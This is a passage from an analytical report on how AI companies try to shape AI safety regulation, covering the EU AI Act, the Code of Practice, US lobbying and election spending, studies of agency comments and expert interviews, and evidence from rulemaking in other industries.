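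But the companies had won a narrower law. The Parliament's version would have required every developer of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The final Act requires this only of developers whose models fall in the upper tier. Corporate Europe Observatory counted one such model in early 2024, GPT-4. The number has grown since, because developers train newer models with more computing power.

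Both start-ups seemed satisfied. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, praised "significant improvements on the finish line".

In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the law. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The overlap does not prove that it had, since Mistral had enough reason to lobby for itself. But the deal undermined Mistral's argument that lighter rules would make Europe less dependent on American companies.

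### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose AI developers only briefly, so the Commission arranged for a Code of Practice to explain how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants commented. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows the Code can more easily show that it complies with the Act.

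Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that companies had better access to the drafters than other participants did and "enjoyed structural advantages" (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The two campaign groups also alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting had conflicts of interest, and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

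The developers would have to carry out the Code and knew best which tests were practical, which is an argument for giving them extra time. But they could have explained this in meetings open to the other participants, who could then have contradicted them.

Industry also objected. In a confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. A trade association complained on its blog, Project DisCo, that the drafting had gone off track early on. The US Mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

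The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, was the last that participants could comment on. In one of the most disputed changes, it moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess to a list of risks to consider. The compulsory list now covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Most frontier developers already covered such weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in their own safety frameworks, so the change brought the Code closer to existing practice. It also suited people, some of them outside industry, who thought the Code should concentrate on catastrophes.

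Another change went against the companies. The final Code, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. This partly restored a requirement that Microsoft had wanted out of the Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), one of the copyright chapter's five measures obliges signatories to respect website owners' objections to the use of their content.

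Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had signed the Code of Practice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Aleph Alpha, which had stopped developing frontier models, accepted the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the safety chapter, which covers systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

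Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the Code was still a burden, at least for a company that releases its models for anyone to download. Other developers' decisions to sign are harder to interpret. A developer may sign because the Code is reasonable, because it is weak, because refusing would attract the regulator's attention, or because signing might also count under other jurisdictions' rules, as OpenAI hoped it would in California.

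### The delay of 2026

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to start a year later. In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the first to December 2027 and the second to August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Companies had been asking for a delay for at least a year. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported in July 2025 that technology businesses and firms using their products had pressed for one, and that the Commission had refused. That month, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause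 in June.

The Commission changed its mind and proposed the delay in November 2025. It mainly argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. That was true, and the people writing them had missed their deadlines. But companies help write these standards, and in 2023 an anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology firms dominated the work on AI. No released document shows that companies deliberately delayed the standards.

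Frontier developers gained less from the postponement than manufacturers and sellers of recruitment or credit-scoring software, because the duties on general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025. Mistral signed the open letter, so at least one model developer wanted the delay, but the aviation and manufacturing companies that also signed had more direct reasons to ask for it.

Governments did not accept every proposal to lighten the rules. The Parliament wanted to move the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery to a different part of the Act, which would have largely exempted those products from the high-risk rules. In an internal note of April 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded "no support" among governments for such a radical change.

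## Spending, public comments, interviews and news reports

Companies fought over SB 1047 and the EU AI Act, which attracted reporters, campaigners and requests for documents, so these two cases may not be typical. Some researchers and watchdog groups have instead looked across the whole field of AI policy, counting lobbying spending, comments sent to federal agencies, the opinions of policy experts, or tactics described in the news. This reduces the risk of generalising from an unusual case, but these totals are weaker evidence of who changed a law than the successive drafts of a bill.

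### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US government must regularly report how much they spend and which subjects they raise. Anthropic first registered in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Meta spent $5.1 million that quarter, Google $3 million and Microsoft $2.3 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic had already spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

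The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $4.1 million and Microsoft $2.6 million, compared with $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology firms, reported these figures in its newsletter *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working that quarter for the same five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia, more than one for every two members of Congress. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

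The totals are inexact. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculated in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million, though spending is rising fast on either count. Infobae attributes the gap to different definitions of lobbying: Nvidia uses one from the tax code, while the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it does not explain why POGO's total is $1.7 million higher than the sum of the same three filings. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which could count some money twice.

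Only part of this money went to lobbying on safety laws. In its third-quarter filing, Anthropic listed AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls, the electricity costs of data centres, and an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence". OpenAI listed more issues related to safety laws, including cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety, but it also listed copyright. Anthropic's spending in 2026 also had an unusual cause, since it had to negotiate with the government over the export controls that took its models offline in June. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies lobby as much to win government support for the industry as to deter regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

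Lobbying filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not its positions, so a company that supported a bill and one that opposed it can file identical entries. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warned readers not to infer support or success from them. Federal filings also generally omit what companies spend on lobbying state legislatures, which have passed all the American AI safety laws so far.

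Even a complete spending total would measure how hard companies tried to influence legislation, not how much they changed it. A company may spend most when it expects to lose and need to spend almost nothing when legislators already agree with it. A letter that costs very little can also change a bill, as Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 appears to have done. AI lobbying reached a record in 2025, led by Microsoft, Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Government. Yet that July, the Senate almost unanimously dropped the moratorium on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted.

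Opponents' spending probably matters too. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did. AI companies therefore face opponents with comparable budgets on copyright, as they did in Brussels, where they lost. Their opponents on catastrophic risk are mostly advocacy groups with far less money. A useful study would compare similar bills on which the two sides' spending differed, but companies don't report their spending bill by bill.

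### Election money and the Bores race

Executives and investors have put much more money into elections than AI companies report spending on lobbying. They do this through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The best known is Leading the Future, which had raised more than $100 million by November 2025 from Andreessen Horowitz, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $37 million on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026, by POGO's count.

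Leading the Future generally opposes AI regulation, especially by the states. Its affiliate Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would preempt state laws. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one of which pledged "tens of millions" of dollars for state candidates who favour the industry.

Brockman's donation is not OpenAI's. The company later supported Illinois's audit law while Brockman, its co-founder, was a major donor to a fund that generally opposes regulation. Both positions could be sincere, but a legislator who hears OpenAI praise a bill and knows that one of its leaders finances attacks on the sponsors of such bills may reasonably wonder which position to believe.

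Some political money also supports AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, complained to reporters that all the money was against regulation, which overlooks this donation. Anthropic's money deserves the same scrutiny as its competitors', since the company also has a stake in the laws that the winning candidates write.

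In November 2025, Leading the Future launched a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He was the fund's first announced target, and his bill was still waiting for the governor's signature. The fund argued that the bill was part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American progress and help China. Bores lost the Democratic primary.

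Bores's defeat alone doesn't show whether the spending against him worked, because he might have lost without it. Primary voters choose between several candidates on many issues, and AI regulation is rarely the main one. The attacks also gave Bores publicity that a state legislator could not easily have bought, so they may have helped him. To estimate their effect, researchers would need polls of similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, or results from many races in which the fund took part.

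Even if the campaign had no effect on the election result, it could still influence legislation, because legislators who believe the money beat Bores might hesitate to sponsor a safety bill. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in 2026, months after the campaign against Bores began, which is some evidence against this. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, so its backers had less reason to fear retaliation than Bores did.

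### Comments on federal AI policy

Before a US agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. Agencies also ask for comments when they only want information. Anyone can reply, and most replies become public, so researchers can use them to look for information capture. If companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should contain more technical material than other people's.

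Tran and colleagues checked this in 40 dockets, the files that agencies open for each proposed rule or request for information. They searched the government's official journal for terms related to AI and kept the dockets that dealt mainly with AI and had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments that were less than two pages long, most of them from individuals, as well as near-identical comments from organised campaigns and files without readable text. That left 2,664 comments, and businesses were the largest group of authors.

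The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations in each comment. They compared its output with documents they had annotated by hand. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of those it should have found. The team then fitted a regression that separates the type of commenter from the length of the comment, and allows for organisations that cite unusually often and dockets that invite more evidence. For a typical organisation and docket, it comes down to this formula:

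expected citations = 4.0 × *r* × (*L* / *L*₀)^1.26

*L* is the length of the comment in words, *L*₀ is a typical length, and *r* is the commenter type's citation rate relative to businesses. Because the exponent is 1.26, a comment twice as long contains about 2.4 times as many citations. The table gives *r* for each type, and the last column is *r* times 4.0, the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length.

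| Type of commenter | Rate relative to businesses (*r*) | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | – | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

In comments of equal length, civil society groups and universities cited 2.3 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among the four types at the bottom of the table could be. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited about eight times as many research articles, and civil society groups cited more of every kind of source.

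This is good evidence against the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. Tran and colleagues point out that it also fits poorly with the industry's frequent calls for evidence-based policy. But trade associations represent many of the same companies, and they cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as individual businesses and more than twice as many government documents. A company can send a short letter with few sources and leave the legal argument to its association, so the figures for businesses understate what the whole industry submits.

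The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, because an earlier study had found this in the food industry. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters they examined cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

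In the paper's data, 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, so its discussion goes too far in saying that businesses most often refer to their own research. However, 64% of the self-cited research in businesses' comments had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. This difference should carry little weight, because it is based on only 117 self-citations by businesses and the researchers present it as a subject for further study.

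The study has several limits when applied to frontier developers. Its "business" category covers any firm that wrote to an agency, and most of these firms do not train AI models. Websites were the most common type of source, but the researchers did not analyse their content. Frontier developers publish many of their test results on their own websites, so a company could supply a lot of technical information without citing any journal articles. The researchers also excluded supplementary attachments, where a company trying to overwhelm an agency might put its longest reports.

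Counting citations also misses information that a company keeps to itself. If a developer tells an agency that a proposed test is impractical and cites nothing, it may have no evidence, or it may have run the test and be withholding the results. The study would count both as comments with few sources, although the second is much closer to information capture.

Tran and colleagues did not measure why commenters cited a source or whether officials took notice. Many of the dockets never led to a binding rule, so there was often no outcome to compare with the comments. Their data also only weakly support their description of civil society groups as "honest brokers", the political scientist Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. An advocacy group can cite research, laws and government reports that all support the one option it prefers, and the researchers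 acknowledge that their data do not show which options a comment endorsed.

### What policy experts thought in 2024

Much lobbying happens at dinners and in private meetings, and people who work in policy may know about influence that no document records. Wei and colleagues therefore held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They wanted to know which outcomes would count as capture of American policy on general-purpose AI and how companies were trying to bring them about.

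The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches, referrals and the staff pages of relevant institutions, and tried to include people with different political views. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, five worked in academia or research, and ten came from civil society, including four in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. That avoided self-serving answers from the companies but left out the people who know best what the companies ask for. Advocacy groups also have an interest in portraying industry as powerful, since this helps them explain their defeats and raise money.

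Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the expert a table of possible mechanisms of influence, asked whether any were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements. The researchers report very high agreement but give no statistic for it.

Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, who define it broadly enough to include any framing of a problem that favours industry. Advocacy, which covers lobbying, meetings and testimony, came up as important in 13. Influence through academia followed with 10, and "information management", in which companies selectively share or withhold what they know, with 9. Deference to people of high status and influence through the media had 7 each. Donations and gifts came up as important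 in only 4.

The experts' examples of agenda-setting are more useful than the count. Several said companies argue that regulation would hurt America in its race with China, or try to steer lawmakers towards regulating uses of AI instead of the models. Both arguments appeared in the later campaigns against state laws. Some experts also worried that companies were setting the agenda for regulation through their voluntary safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might welcome a law based on its existing practices because complying would cost it little and competitors would have to adopt the same practices.

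Most of the experts interviewed feared weak regulation, or none, more than rules designed to keep out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought barriers to entry made little sense as a motive when training a model could already cost a billion dollars. This pattern fits the large developers' opposition to SB 1047. Most of the experts also did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

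A count of opinions shows how widely a group holds a belief, not how strong the effect is, so fifteen mentions of agenda-setting do not make it nearly four times as powerful as donations. Agenda-setting is also a very broad category. Almost any argument a company makes in public could count, and experts who had just read the definition in a table were more likely to recognise examples of it. The experts probably followed the same news and knew some of the same people, so their answers are not 17 independent observations.

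The answers also date from before SB 1047's first committee hearing and well before Leading the Future existed. One expert who did not rank donations among the main mechanisms expected them to become important, and that prediction has held up well. The low count for donations may therefore be accurate for early 2024 but out of date now. Asking the legislators and staff who wrote SB 53 why they accepted each amendment would reveal more about what caused the changes than general impressions of the industry can.

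### Capture mechanisms in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest catalogue of industry tactics in AI policy. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss news articles and earlier studies, and listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories. The mechanisms include lobbying, bribery, the revolving door between government and industry, hyping a technology, sponsoring events and complaining publicly that rules are unfair.

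The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It tested the list on 25 articles drawn at random from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 came from Reuters. To find them, the team searched Google News for AI policy articles published around four events: the EU's final negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the title, selected 181 that seemed relevant and credible, and sampled 75 from the three periods in which the events fell.

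Two members of the team read each article separately and noted which mechanisms it described. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the other 35. The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. One reader had labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, but the team removed the label because it decided that coercion required an explicit threat.

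Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but another team might still have reached a different result. If two people who helped design the categories disagree completely about a third of the articles, the categories are hard to apply. The final numbers therefore depend partly on how this group resolved its disagreements.

After these discussions, the team had 249 instances, and only 11 of the 100 articles contained none. The two most common categories were influence on public debate and knowledge, and "elusion of law", the researchers' term for conduct that violates the letter or spirit of existing laws. Disregard for existing laws appeared in 17% of the articles, and contentious interpretations of them in 14%. These cases mostly involved competition, privacy, copyright and labour law rather than AI safety. Almost half of the articles also contained arguments that the researchers saw as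 justifying capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16%) or amounts to red tape (15%).

The results depended heavily on how the team chose its articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared with one another, but in only 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The shared articles were ones that people worried about capture had noticed, so they probably overstate how often news about AI regulation involves lobbying. The Reuters sample probably understates how much lobbying takes place, because private meetings become news only if somebody finds out about them, while lawsuits and speeches are public from the start.

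The search also favoured some mechanisms. The Reuters sample included only articles with at least one of a set of words in the title, such as "antitrust", "CEO", "Google" or "OpenAI". Those words bring in lawsuits against companies and statements by their executives, which are the natural sources of the two most common categories. Executives and ministers also make the most speeches in the periods around summits. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have become more active, but the summit's emphasis on investment or a change in Reuters' reporting could also explain the rise.

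More fundamentally, the team's test is much looser than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. Birhane and colleagues count an attempt as an instance of a capture mechanism even if it failed or the company's argument was right. For example, a developer's warning about conflicting state rules would count even if the developer then lost the vote. The team did not count cases in which companies lost or advocacy groups won, so its method could not show that industry influence was weak.

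The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not show whether the mechanisms changed any rules. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat corporate influence as an emergency therefore needs other evidence. Their list of mechanisms is still a useful guide to what someone investigating a particular law should look for.

### Agreements and conflicts

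Only one of the 17 experts interviewed raised "information overload", in which companies swamp officials with material. Businesses also supplied fewer sources than most other organisations in their public comments to agencies. AI companies therefore do not seem to usually gain influence by flooding officials with evidence, at least in the United States.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether companies exploit their superior knowledge. Experts cited information management in nine interviews, whereas Tran and colleagues found no sign that businesses used an information advantage in their comments. Both could be right, because a company can exploit what it knows by staying silent. Researchers could test this by comparing what a developer told an agency with internal test results that later became public through a court case or a whistleblower. If the company had left out results that contradicted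 its advice, the experts' view would be much better supported.

The experts and the news reports both rank influence on public debate at or near the top. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Birhane and colleagues drew on Wei and colleagues' study in their review of earlier work, and the experts presumably got some of their impressions from the news. The campaign spending is a more independent source of evidence. Donors would hardly have given Leading the Future more than $100 million if they thought public opinion and elections had no effect on AI policy. They may be wrong about what their money achieves, but they have a strong reason to think carefully about it.

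The news reports differ from the other sources on lobbying. Advocacy came up as an important channel in 13 of the 17 interviews, and the companies' own filings show record spending, but only two of the 75 Reuters articles mentioned lobbying. The filings are the better evidence here because companies must legally submit them, whether or not journalists cover the subject.

None of this work compares what companies asked for with what the final rules said across many decisions, which is the one measurement that would show influence directly. AI law is too new to have produced many such decisions, but older regulated industries have produced thousands.

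## Measured effects of company advice in other regulated industries

American federal agencies issued 3,410 rules in 2015, about 30 for every law Congress passed that year, according to *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019). Agencies publish both the proposed and final versions of a rule, so researchers can compare thousands of requests with both texts. They cannot yet do this for AI safety laws.

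### Business comments and final rules

Two early studies, from 1998 and 2002, found little evidence that businesses influenced rules more than other commenters did. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, found the opposite. They analysed more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, which had drawn almost 1,700 comments, and tested whether commenters' wishes predicted the content of the final rules. Only business comments had an important influence, and their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. This evidence is weaker than the number of comments suggests, because the study measured changes in rules and covered only a few dozen of them.

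Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that interest groups had less influence on the rules when Congress was paying attention.

Alexander Love applied a stricter test in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise. He checked whether the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 changed when an agency cited a comment. About two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies answer these groups carefully to protect the rule in court, while keeping the policy they wanted.

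Love's result means that a citation is a poor measure of influence. It does not show that two-thirds of the cited commenters lost, because a company that supports a proposal gets what it wants when the text stays the same.

*Comments that Count* (2026) examines corporate governance rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Letters from public companies were more likely than other letters to be cited and to lead to material changes that the companies wanted, particularly changes that favoured managers. The companies that wrote often had weaker governance, so they probably had more to lose from strict rules. These results are compatible with his, since companies can do better than other commenters even if agencies refuse most of what they request.

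Success also depends on what a company requests. Stuart Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. A company can therefore have a high success rate because of small drafting corrections. The same caution applies to counting Anthropic's successful requests on SB 1047, since the company called most of its requests minor.

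The largest study so far is by Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*. They collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to split the rules into provisions and the comments into specific claims, then match the two. When an agency modified a provision, it directly adopted the wording of 10.8% of the matching comments and responded to another 11.8% in its own words. For provisions the agency added, the figures were 26% and 32%.

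These percentages leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they do not show that agencies accept a quarter or half of all requests. The researchers could link only about 18% of all comments to any response from the agency. The labels are also imperfect. When people checked 70 of the decisions about direct uptake, they confirmed 80% of them.

### How often rules change anyway

A change that follows a request is weaker evidence of influence if the text would probably have changed anyway, as it often does in federal rulemaking. Only a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule, according to Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Spangher and colleagues find that 57% of provisions survive, probably because they define survival differently. By either measure, agencies rewrite or drop so much of what they propose that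 many requests will match the final rule by chance.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) looked for influence beyond this background rate. They matched 70,075 usable comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings to individual obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

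Much of that gap may come from differences between rulemakings, since a controversial rule attracts more comments and more revisions. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the 95% confidence interval (0.83 to 2.87) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. It also made no clear difference whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation. The agency revised 68% of those with at least one supporter and 62% of those with at least one opponent.

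Organisations did not seem to win the bigger changes, either. They made up most of the commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the agency reworded, but on only 57% of those that it changed in substance. This comparison covers just 116 obligations, and the researchers had to guess from the titles of comments which comments came from organisations. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises earlier, because only some groups have the resources to find and contest the obligations that matter to them.

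### Influence before a proposal is public

Someone may have requested a revision in a meeting even if nobody requested it in a public comment. *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) describes a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. EPA officials had an average of 178 meetings with interested parties before publishing each proposal. Regulated firms had 170 times as many meetings as the people the rules would protect, and for more than half of the rules, only the firms and their representatives met officials. Regulators held about 450 meetings before proposing the Volcker rule, which limits speculative trading by banks, and 93% of those meetings were with financial institutions or their representatives.

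The regulated firms also sent 81% of the detailed comments on the 90 EPA rules, and 83% of the changes that EPA made in response to comments weakened the rule. Pierce sees this as a powerful bias towards regulated firms. However, because the two percentages are almost the same, an official who gave every detailed comment equal weight might have produced a similar result. The bias may therefore lie mainly in who had the money and motivation to take part.

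Agencies have a legal reason to settle the main questions before they propose a rule, because a court can strike down a final rule that the proposal did not adequately foreshadow. Studies that compare the proposal with the final rule miss any influence companies had before the proposal appeared. They can also confuse different influences at the end of the process, when a White House office reviews important rules. Yackee reports that the content of contentious rules, which groups had lobbied on during this review, changed by an average of 18% while the office had them.

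### Money and policy change in Congress

The best-known study of lobbying in Congress is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. They interviewed Washington lobbyists, drew a sample of 98 issues the lobbyists were working on, and followed each for up to four years. Policy did not change on most of these issues. The side with more money, staff and members was only slightly more likely to win.

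One reason is that rich organisations often opposed each other, or joined coalitions with poorer ones. Another is that the policies in force already reflected earlier contests, which rich organisations may have won. Money could therefore have a strong influence on the law as a whole even if it is only weakly linked to new victories.

In AI policy, the status quo favors whichever side wants no new law. This helped the opponents of SB 1047, who needed only a veto, and has hurt companies that want Congress to override state laws, since that requires a new statute.

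The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that policy historians often credit significant policy changes to advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although businesses and trade associations far outnumber these groups. But histories of policy changes leave out the changes that businesses prevented.

### How text-matching detects copied bills

Some groups publish or circulate model bills, which are complete drafts that any state legislator can introduce. The best known is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies. Researchers can detect copies of its bills with software similar to what teachers use to catch plagiarism.

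A simple version breaks each text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words. It then divides the number of sequences that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose a model bill includes the sentence "A developer shall report each safety incident within 15 days". If a state bill copies this sentence but changes the deadline to 72 hours, the two versions share six sequences out of ten, for a score of 0.6. If the state bill instead reads "Developers must tell the state about any safety incident no later than 15 days afterwards", they share none and score 0. The software therefore rates the sentence with a different deadline as a partial copy and misses the reworded sentence that keeps the 15-day deadline.

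Practical systems improve on this by ignoring phrases that appear in nearly every bill, and they can align passages with a few words added or removed. But the basic problem remains. Fan and Yao had people check their similarity measure and found that it didn't reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared ALEC's model bills with state legislation. Legislators relied on ALEC more if they were conservative or lacked the time and staff to develop their own policies. Both results fit Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists provide free staff work for their allies. They also suggest that a company's draft AI bill would have its best chance in a state that, unlike California, has a part-time legislature with few staff.

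Copied text can show where a bill's words came from, but not whether the bill would have passed without them. Text-matching also misses a company's influence when the company explains its idea in a meeting and a legislative lawyer writes the clause, or when the company persuades a legislator to drop a bill. A match can also point to the wrong source. New York's amended law would closely match California's no matter who first suggested the shared provisions.

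*Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) tried a broader method, text classification, to tell federal bills that attracted lobbying from those that did not. The premise was that lobbying changes bills in recognisable ways. But lobbyists choose which bills to work on, so the software may be detecting the subjects that interest them instead of the passages they wrote.

### Citigroup and the derivatives bill

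The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, required banks to move some of their derivatives trading out of units with government-insured deposits, so that taxpayers would not have to cover the losses. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In 2013, a House bill proposed to let banks keep most of this trading in those units.

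The New York Times obtained emails about the bill and reported in May 2013 that more than 70 of its 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Two crucial paragraphs, which Citigroup had prepared with other banks, appeared in the bill almost word for word. The House passed the bill that October by 292 to 122, but the Senate never voted on it. In December 2014, congressional negotiators put nearly identical language into a large spending bill that the government needed to stay open, and President Obama signed it.

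This is much better evidence of authorship than anything in the record of the AI safety laws, but it is weaker evidence that Citigroup changed the policy. Other banks wanted the same change, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, had questioned whether the original requirement made banks safer. Congress might have relaxed the requirement even without Citigroup's wording.

The provision finally passed as part of the budget, though, so members who opposed it had to vote against the whole budget to reject it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many members supported it. Supporters of federal preemption have tried to use the annual defence bill in the same way.

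It is harder to judge whether the change harmed the public. The original requirement was supposed to protect taxpayers in a rare crisis, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the change was harmless. The effects of laws against AI catastrophes will be hard to judge for the same reason.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In June 2009, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold about half of the country's cigarettes, had supported the legislation for years, as had leading public health groups. Its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", arguing that limits on advertising would stop smaller brands from winning over Marlboro smokers and that the need for FDA permission would keep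 new products off the market.

Philip Morris kept about half of the market in the years that followed, as its rivals had predicted. But it already had that share before the law, and smokers tend to stay loyal to a brand. To tell whether the law helped the company keep its share, one would need to know how market shares would have moved if Congress had done nothing.

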